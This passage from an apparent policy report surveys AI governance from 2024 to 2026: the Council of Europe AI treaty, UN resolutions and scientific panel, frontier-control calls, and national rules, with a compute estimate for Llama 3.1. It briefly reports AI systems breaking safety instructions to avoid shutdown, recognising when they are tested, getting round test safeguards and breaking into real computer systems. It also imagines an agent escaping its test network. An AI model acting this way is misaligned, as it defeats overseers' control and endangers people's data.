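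The US, Canada and Japan had no vote because they were only observers at the Council of Europe, but they could still bargain with their signatures. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, pointed out in *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* that the treaty would have less power and reach without those signatures.

In March 2024 the negotiators agreed on a text that requires every state to address the risks that private companies' AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but lets each state choose how. A state can apply the treaty's principles and duties to companies in full, or it can take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change it later. Under a separate clause, a federal state such as the US can limit its obligations in areas where its constituent states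 make the law.

It is hard to establish how much of this the US caused. Stoyanova asked for the governments' negotiating positions, but they are not public, which is normal for the Council of Europe. However, press reports and the changes between drafts are consistent with each other. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study by the Berlin think tank GPPi, also concludes that the US and the European Commission dominated the discussions.

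### Security, defence and research

The treaty has three exemptions that work differently. National defence is entirely outside its scope. The drafters copied this wording from the Council of Europe's statute, which bars the organisation from dealing with defence.

A state is "not required" to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, whether an intelligence agency or a private contractor carries them out. It must still respect international law, including human rights law. Ordinary policing is not exempt, so the treaty would cover a system that police use to investigate burglaries, but not necessarily one that a spy agency uses to find foreign agents.

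Research and development are exempt until a system is "made available for use", unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory experiment on a closed computer network would be exempt, but a test in which an AI agent got out of its test network and reached people's medical records probably would not be.

### A chatbot under the lighter option

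Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot. Its country has ratified the treaty and chosen "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine did when it signed.

The company has no duties under the treaty, because only states and the EU can be parties. Its government must act, and the explanatory report specifies that acknowledging the risks is not enough. But the report allows voluntary measures, so the government could negotiate a code of conduct with chatbot makers, rely on its existing privacy law for the rest, and describe both in its report to the Conference.

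Under the treaty, the state would not have to make the company tell users that they are talking to a machine. It also would not have to require tests before release, or records that a user could consult after being harmed. Its other human rights obligations, such as those on privacy, would still apply.

Norway has chosen to apply the treaty's principles and duties to private companies, so it would have to "seek to ensure", as appropriate, that users know they are talking to a chatbot. If a tax office put the same chatbot on its website, the first government would have this duty too, despite choosing the lighter option, because the treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. The explanatory report gives chatbots on government websites as a likely case for notifying users.

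The two options may differ less than the dispute over them suggests. Stoyanova finds them hard to distinguish clearly, because even a state that applies the treaty in full is largely free to choose its measures.

### Little about frontier safety

The explanatory report lists the Bletchley Declaration among the texts that inspired the negotiations, and says the drafters took the G7's Hiroshima code into account. Very little of the material on severe risks in those two documents reached the treaty, which does not mention frontier models, biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The treaty also sets no capability thresholds and does not give governments the right to test companies' models.

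Some of the treaty's provisions could still be useful for frontier safety. The article on reliability allows for security requirements, and the explanatory report says that AI systems should be "secure and safe by design". For systems that make or substantially inform decisions affecting human rights, the report recommends human oversight and, where appropriate, built-in limits that the systems cannot override. Governments must also exchange information, as appropriate, about significant risks to human rights, including risks that arise in research. This duty applies despite the research exemption, so it could support warnings about a dangerous unreleased model.

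A lawyer could also argue that a model that helps someone make a biological weapon threatens the right to life, and that governments must therefore manage the risk. The argument is sound, but its effect still depends on how each government chooses to cover private companies. The US, home to many frontier developers, pushed hardest for a lighter option. Much of the danger may also arise before release, when the research exemption applies. The treaty does not define "made available for use", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers a model that only the developer's own staff use.

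### The charge that negotiators watered it down

Many of the critics were in Europe, and some worked for European institutions. In January 2024 hundreds of AI experts signed an open letter sponsored by CAIDP that urged negotiators not "to abdicate our rights". Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch warned of "a blank check for Big Tech". During the final week of talks the EU's data protection supervisor said the text had strayed from its original aim, according to CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty*.

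The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, had to give an opinion before ministers could adopt the treaty. It approved the opinion unanimously, calling the separate approach to private companies "a significant loophole". It urged member states to close the loophole by choosing to apply the treaty in full to companies.

The drafters reply in the explanatory report that countries with very different legal systems needed some flexibility. They expect states that choose the lighter option to change their approach as their regulation of companies develops. The 2020 feasibility study, written before the dispute over companies, had similarly argued that states would accept broad principles more readily than detailed duties. Stoyanova partly agrees. She finds that the negotiators lowered the level of protection, but does not think abstract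 duties are necessarily weak, since human rights law can give them content. European judges might, for example, use the treaty's principles to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights.

The critics are right about the text, as a comparison of the drafts shows. The concession won the signatures of all five governments that had threatened to stay out, but none of them had ratified the treaty two years later. A stricter treaty might have had fewer signatures and the same number of ratifications.

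### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. It enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. On 23 October 2026, the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. Even if four more had ratified the next day, the treaty could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

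| Signatory | Signed | Ratified | Declared choice on private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 5 September 2024 | 15 May 2026 | Full duties, through the AI Act |
| UK | 5 September 2024 | No | None yet |
| US | 5 September 2024 | No | None yet |
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | No | Full duties |
| Canada, Japan | 11 February 2025 | No | None yet |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | No | Other appropriate measures |

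The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported. Ratifying was easy for the EU, which plans to implement the treaty through the AI Act and other existing laws. No EU country has signed in its own name. A Council of Europe leaflet counts "all G7 members" among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are covered only through the EU.

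This makes it harder to get the three ratifications needed from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Unless EU countries start to join separately, the three must come from the Council's 19 other members, 15 of which have signed.

The UK is one of them. It could probably ratify without a new AI law, because the treaty leaves so much to existing measures, but it had not done so by late October 2026. The Biden administration signed for the US, and the Trump administration has not withdrawn the signature. US ratification would normally require a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Trump, who rejects "globalist regulation", is unlikely to seek it.

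GPPi thinks the treaty's future value will depend on whether countries outside Europe ratify it. For now, only those that took part in the negotiations can. China, India and most other countries would have to wait until the treaty is in force, and would then need an invitation that every existing party agreed to.

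## The United Nations resolutions and the Global Digital Compact

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, so its work on AI had the widest membership of any international effort in 2024. Most of these governments had no part in drafting the Council of Europe's treaty. The Assembly adopted a resolution on AI led by the US in March and another led by China in July. In September it adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which governments promised to set up a scientific panel on AI and hold regular meetings about governing it.

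The Assembly can create UN bodies and decide the UN's budget, but on most other subjects it can only make recommendations. A government that votes for a resolution on AI does not have to change its laws.

### The American resolution and the Chinese one

| | 21 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | US | China |
| Title | Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems for sustainable development | Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of AI |
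| Co-sponsors | More than 120 countries, including China | More than 140 countries, including the US |
| Adopted | Without a vote | Without a vote |

The American text covers safety in more detail. In it, governments encourage developers and each other to identify, test for and reduce a system's risks before deployment, and to develop tools such as watermarks that work across borders. They also call on states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The risks they list include discrimination, false information, accidents and malicious use, but they do not single out frontier models, biological weapons or loss of control, which many of the same governments had discussed at Bletchley four months earlier.

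Capacity building means giving a country the training, computers, data and technical help it needs to use and develop AI. The Chinese resolution is entirely about capacity building, which is one of several subjects in the American resolution. China's diplomats kept the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" but added little about how to make a system safe. They also included a call for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment. Because this call was only a recommendation, the US could co-sponsor the resolution without relaxing its controls on chip exports. China could then quote the call when it complained about those controls.

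The two rivals sponsored each other's resolutions, even though the second came seven weeks after their talks in Geneva had ended without an agreement. Each gave up little by doing so. Both texts leave out military AI, which worried the two governments most, and neither contains a deadline or a way of checking compliance. Refusing to sponsor a resolution about development would also have annoyed many poorer countries whose support both powers wanted.

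### What it means to adopt a text by consensus

The Assembly adopts a resolution by consensus when no member asks for a vote. Consensus is weaker than unanimous support, because governments may dislike parts of a text but let it pass if they expect to lose a vote or expect the resolution not to affect them. Their delegates can state their reservations for the record.

Under consensus, any government can insist on a vote, but it then needs a majority to get its way, so no country has a veto. On 22 September 2024, Russia proposed a late amendment to the Pact for the Future, the wider agreement to which the Global Digital Compact is attached. A large majority voted not to consider the amendment, and the General Assembly then adopted the pact without a vote, despite objections from Russia and several other countries.

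The two AI resolutions of 2024 are therefore good evidence that no government thought them worth opposing in public, but not that governments agreed on what makes an AI system safe.

### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked 39 experts to advise him on how to govern AI. This High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its best-known finding is a count of how many countries had taken part in seven initiatives outside the UN:

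- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's treaty (2022–2024)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024)

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US had taken part in all seven initiatives. Another 118 countries, mainly in the global South, had taken part in none, and the remaining 68 had taken part in some.

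The experts counted a country if it had endorsed the text or, for the treaty, joined the drafting group. EU membership alone was not enough, so they counted Ireland for the Bletchley Declaration, which it endorsed itself, but not for the Seoul ministers' statement, which Ireland endorsed only through the EU.

The figure of seven follows from the experts' choice of initiatives. One of them was a G7 statement, so only the G7's seven member countries could have taken part in all of them. If the experts had left out that statement, more countries might have qualified.

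The figure of 118 countries is more informative, since it means that 61% of UN members had joined none of the main international efforts. These countries may still have taken part in other discussions of AI, because the experts left out regional initiatives, such as those of the African Union, and the UN's own work, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Some of the main efforts were also open to countries outside the groups that led them. A country cannot join the G7 by asking, but Egypt and other countries outside the OECD have adopted its AI principles. Some governments may have lacked the staff to follow the subject or had more urgent things to do.

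In another way, the count understates the problem, because it counts a country that endorsed a finished text the same as one that wrote it. A repeat of the count would probably find fewer countries with no involvement, because 87 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration in 2026. But Indian officials had almost finished that text before leaders arrived, and signing at that stage gives a government very little influence.

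### What the Compact decided

The Global Digital Compact covers many subjects besides AI, including internet access and data. On AI, governments decided to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel and begin a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which the advisory body had recommended. The advisory body had also recommended a global fund to help countries that lack computing power and skills, but governments only asked Guterres to suggest voluntary ways of paying for such help.

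The Global Digital Compact left the details of the panel and the dialogue to later negotiations, which Costa Rica and Spain led and which took another eleven months. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that negotiates alongside China, said that the "considerable flexibility" it had shown did not mean it had given up its priorities, above all capacity building, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

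The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals, not as government representatives. No more than two may have the same nationality or employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose their conflicts of interest. Each year they summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in a report that should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They cannot make rules or enforce standards.

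The dialogue is a meeting of up to two days a year, open to governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its subjects include safe AI, capacity building, human rights and the interoperability of national approaches. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting, so governments do not have to negotiate a closing text. At the second meeting, the co-chairs will try to get governments to agree on "common understandings", which will feed into a review of the Compact. The panel and the dialogue cover only civil uses of AI.

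The Assembly gave neither body a budget of its own. The UN has to staff both from existing resources, and the Assembly invited states, companies and foundations to contribute, provided they do so publicly.

### The American vote against the panel

The US had let the resolution pass in August 2025. Six months later, when the Assembly was due to appoint the 40 panel members Guterres had recommended, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote. She called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

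The Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The US and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Ukraine supported the panel but suspected that the Russian nominee had a conflict of interest.

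The panel's members can't regulate anything, so the American complaint that the UN might "regulate or stifle" new technology does not fit this panel well. The US could make a better argument that a UN report may shape what other governments do later, and that it would have little control over the report. The vote did not keep Americans off the panel. Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer are members, and the US and China each have two nationals on it, the most the rules allow.

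Britain voted for the panel, and its delegate urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. This was sensible advice, because the panel's influence depends on whether governments trust it.

### A first report in under five months

The panel held its first meeting online, soon after the New Delhi summit of February 2026. Guterres told the members at that meeting that they were "in a race against time" because their first report was due before the July dialogue (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The members chose Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

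The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel warns that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that some systems have broken their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. It also found that leading systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, which could make test results misleading.

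Their findings on who can do something about this are more relevant to international coordination. The US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. Governments and companies already use dozens of sets of AI rules and principles but rarely measure whether they work. This supports the Group of 77's case for capacity building. It also suggests why capacity building and safety are hard to separate, since a government without testers has to take the word of a developer or another government that a model is safe.

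The report represents a "broad consensus" of the 40 members, though no member has to agree with every point. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies. Within a week, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in an article that the report does not establish the panel's independence. The panel's first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

### Two scientific reports with the same chair

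By then Bengio was also responsible for the International AI Safety Report, the older project that governments had welcomed at Bletchley.

| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate from | The UN General Assembly | The countries at the Bletchley summit |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, civil uses only | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
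| Experts | 40 members, whom the Assembly appoints for three years | More than 100 contributors |
| Role of governments | Vote on the members and hear the report | Nominate advisers: 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |

Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content of the safety report, and the UN panel claims the same freedom. Both review existing research and do no testing of their own, and both describe the same "evidence dilemma" about when governments should act.

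The panel must cover much more than the safety report, including education, jobs, child safety, culture and the environment, and its members plan separate briefs on some of these. The safety report can go deeper into the few risks that could be most severe, so it is probably still the better guide for someone designing tests of frontier models. The panel's advantage is that it reports to every UN member, including the many countries that have no adviser on the safety report. If both groups keep reaching the same conclusions about severe risks, governments will find it harder to dismiss them as a concern of rich countries. However, the two reports have the same chair, so their agreement would not be fully independent confirmation.

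### The first Global Dialogue

Governments launched the dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, according to IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance*, and held the first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, said in the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that it was the first meeting of all UN members devoted to governing AI.

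The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments ranked capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. As in New Delhi, most of the governments had no frontier developer of their own.

The US took part despite its vote in February, but only at working level. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about economic growth and the adoption of AI. Viola warned against a race to the bottom and asked for a credible scientific basis for decisions.

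Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion among specialists two weeks later. Several thought Geneva had given governments in the global South their first real chance to influence AI governance, and that the panel's report had moved the UN's discussion beyond capacity building and into safety. Others found the session abstract and could not see what would come next.

The dialogue's future is also uncertain. The resolution provides for no sessions after the next one, due in New York in May 2027, though the Assembly can extend the dialogue when it reviews the Compact. Meanwhile, the US and China have been building their own groups. In June the US and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a "pro-growth" approach to AI, and in July 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China had proposed. A government with a small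 foreign ministry may have to choose which meetings to attend.

### The September 2026 call for control

On 21 September 2026, at the start of the UN's annual gathering of leaders, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a short statement that went further than anything the Assembly had adopted. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites recent cases in which AI systems got round the safeguards in their tests and broke into real computer systems. The signatories make three requests:

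1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

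Leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed on the first day, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Eight of the countries belong to the EU, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The others include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

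The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign, so the countries asking for control have very little of the technology they want to control. The UK's absence is notable because it held the first AI summit and has the best-funded safety institute. That same week, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement when the UK took over the G20 presidency.

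The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the leaders wanted binding measures, but the wording of their statement is less clear. The leaders address the demand for mandatory testing to companies, but only a legislature can make a test legally mandatory, and none of the signatories promised in the statement to pass a law.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the request for an institution is also vague. The leaders do not name the thresholds at which states would meet. Ministers at the Seoul summit had planned to propose shared thresholds by February 2025, but governments still had none. An institution might do this work better than a series of summits, because it would have permanent staff and would not depend on each host's interests.

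Verification would be much harder. A majority in the General Assembly could set up a new body over American objections, as it did when it appointed the panel, but it could not make the US or China open a company's laboratories to inspectors. That would require their agreement in a treaty or an order from the Security Council, where both have a veto. Guterres welcomed the call, but his support cannot replace their consent.

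### From the call to the Paris declaration

The Security Council met to discuss AI two days after the call. On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, also asked for an international body. It would set standards for containing AI models capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the Azerbaijani news agency Report's summary of a Reuters article. The scientists thought that frontier models should at first have no connection to outside networks.

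A few days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Her statement is in tension with von der Leyen's signature on the call. The Commission may mean that the Act is enough inside the EU, in which case there would still be a case for an institution that covers the rest of the world.

The most concrete result so far is a declaration that governments, companies and research groups signed in Paris on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the September call among the efforts it builds on. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive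 results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of tests and results. They expect existing bodies, including the international network of safety institutes, to help.

Only six countries signed the declaration on the day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had also signed the September call, but most of the call's supporters had not yet signed the declaration. Ten companies signed too, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, whereas the General Assembly's texts have no company signatories. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign. In Paris, France gained promises from two leading American developers even though the American government did not sign. If those companies publish comparable test results, smaller countries could use them without waiting for a UN institution.

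## National AI rules and why they did not converge

The mandatory tests that leaders called for in September 2026 would depend on domestic law. By the end of 2024 the EU, the US, California, the UK, China and South Korea had each decided how far to regulate. They disagreed about which models to cover, what to ask of developers and who should check that developers had done it.

### Six sets of rules at the end of 2024

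| Rules | Covers | Main duties | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (chapter on models) | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; for the largest models also evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | European Commission, through the AI Office | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
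| US executive order of October 2023 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; owners of very large computing clusters | Reports on training plans, security and test results | Commerce Department | January 2024 |
| California's SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Safety plans, tests and a way to shut the model down | State attorney general | Never, because of a veto in September 2024 |
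| UK principles | Companies that existing regulators already supervise | No new legal duties | Existing regulators, each in its own field | 2023 |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Providers of services to the public in mainland China | Lawful training data, limits on content, labels; for influential services also a security assessment and registration | Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies | August 2023 |
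| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI businesses that serve the Korean market | Labels on AI-generated content, extra care with "high-impact" uses, safety measures for the largest models | Ministry of Science and ICT | January 2026 |

Most of the EU AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, including "high-risk" ones such as software that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers the models themselves. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose "systemic risk", and it requires their developers to look for severe risks and reduce them. According to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024),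 only a handful of companies were building such models at the time.

President Biden based his order's reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The order required developers to tell the government about planned training, the security of their model weights and the results of tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the duty began at 10^23 operations. These provisions gave the Commerce Department information but no power to stop a model's release.

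SB 1047 would have gone further. The state attorney general could have held developers liable for harm caused by models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Brice (2024) pointed out in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the bill would also have set a de facto national standard, because Congress had passed no law of its own.

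The British government published five principles in 2023, including fairness and transparency, and left regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office to apply them under existing laws. No regulator was responsible for frontier models specifically. China's measures apply to services offered to the public, whatever the size of the model behind them, and exempt research that the public cannot use. South Korea's legislators passed their law on 26 December 2024 and left the compute threshold for the largest models to a later decree. The law's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000.

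### What training compute measures

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts its training data well. A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) this takes, each a small calculation such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The EU's threshold for training compute is 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and the US threshold was ten times higher.

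Companies can estimate the total from the design of the model or from the hardware. For many language models, the European Commission accepts this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the model processes in training. The factor of 6 comes from the operations each parameter takes part in for each token, which are about two when the model processes the token and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameter.

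The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Either estimate may be off by up to 30%.

Regulators like to use training compute as a measure because companies have to plan it in advance, so they can tell before training begins whether a rule will apply. The Commission admits that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

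### One model under six sets of rules

Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's technical paper, the model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the total Meta reported. Reaching it would take 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips about eight weeks at half their peak speed.

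The model's training compute was therefore almost four times the EU threshold and 38% of the American one. A 30% error would not move it across either threshold. Meta's figure covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage, whereas the EU also counts later training and some of the compute used to generate training data. But that extra work would have needed more than one and a half times as much compute as pre-training to take the model over the American threshold.

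In the US, Meta did not have to report this model. It would have had to report plans for a successor trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a data centre capable of 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed. SB 1047 would not have covered the model even if Newsom had signed it.

British law imposed no special duties on Meta. The UK institute could test Llama because its weights were public, and did so with its American and Singaporean counterparts. China's measures did not apply to Meta unless it offered a service to the public there, but a Chinese company that built a public chatbot on Llama would have been responsible for the chatbot's output. South Korea's decree later also set its threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, so the safety duties did not cover the model there either, though a company using it to serve Koreans may have to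 label the content it generates.

On paper, only the EU required Meta to evaluate this model for severe risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. But the EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply. A model offered as a free download in Europe counts as on the market. As of December 2026, more than two years after the release, none of the six sets of rules had obliged Meta to test the model.

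The extra time also covers later versions of a model. The Commission treats everything a developer builds on the same pre-training run as one model, so a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta fine-tuned in 2026 could still have until 2027 to comply. A model from a new pre-training run would have to comply from its release.

Meta might even escape the heaviest duties, which apply to models with "systemic risk." That classification depends on a model matching the most advanced ones of the day, and a developer that notifies the Commission can submit evidence that its model does not. By 2027, Meta could plausibly argue this for a model from 2024, but it would have to prove its case and carry out the duties while the Commission decided. It could not rely on its safeguards, because the Commission counts the risk a model would pose without them.

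### When open weights count as open source

The EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B therefore cannot qualify. The *Llama 3.1 Community License* would disqualify it anyway, because it requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released to ask Meta for permission to use it. The European Commission lists limits on the number of users as an example of terms that are not open source.

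Meta used the same licence for two smaller versions, which it trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The estimates below use the Commission's formula.

| Llama 3.1 version | Training compute | EU duties under Meta's licence | EU duties under a fully open licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 7 × 10^23 | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data | Copyright policy and summary only |
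| 70 billion parameters | 6 × 10^24 | The same | The same |
| 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10^25 | All of these and the systemic-risk duties | No reduction |

A fully open licence would therefore save Meta work on the smaller models, which are less likely to be dangerous, but not on the largest. This is sensible for safety, since nobody can recall published weights. The Commission also lets developers include reasonable restrictions on dangerous uses in an open-source licence.

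Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's code of practice (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). It must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, and the Commission has warned that companies that do not sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

### American rules after January 2025

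President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. States then took the lead. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In September Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to the bill he had vetoed. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

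New York and Illinois have also passed frontier safety laws. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Trump responded in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department taskforce to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding. By May 2026 other parts of the plan had stalled, including the Commerce Department's list of state laws it deemed onerous, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

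Colorado still backed down from its 2024 law to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, and before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

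Technology companies want Congress to replace state AI laws with one national standard. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI. In return, the largest developers would have had to hire independent auditors every six months and would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

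The two put the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would require developers of models above 10^26 operations to publish risk plans, report incidents and accept outside reviews. Trahan's office said the bill would turn the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a rewrite that would allow stricter state laws to remain in force. Her party had won both chambers of Congress earlier that month, but its leaders have not decided how to handle AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

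### The federal order of June 2026

In May 2026, the US administration considered requiring government clearance before some AI models were released, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how quickly AI might help attackers exploit software flaws. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to US drug approval.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, stopped short of this. Developers may choose whether to let the government examine a new model for 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order also requires agencies to develop classified tests of cyber ability, which will determine whether a system is a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or the agencies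 define the term narrowly.

The US government has not always relied on voluntary cooperation. According to the same briefing, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. Developers therefore can't be sure that following the published rules will keep their models on the market, and other governments can't tell from those rules when the United States will intervene.

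### What the EU enforced, and what the UK left out

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from AI model developers, test their models, and order developers to withdraw a model. It can also fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Days earlier, the EU had postponed its duties for high-risk uses through a law called the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), systems for uses such as recruitment now have until 2 December 2027, a 16-month delay, and AI inside products such as machinery has until 2 August 2028, a one-year delay. But the Omnibus also added bans on AI tools for making child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent.

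The UK still has no law for frontier models. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but it never introduced a bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no such bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

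### Why the rules stayed different

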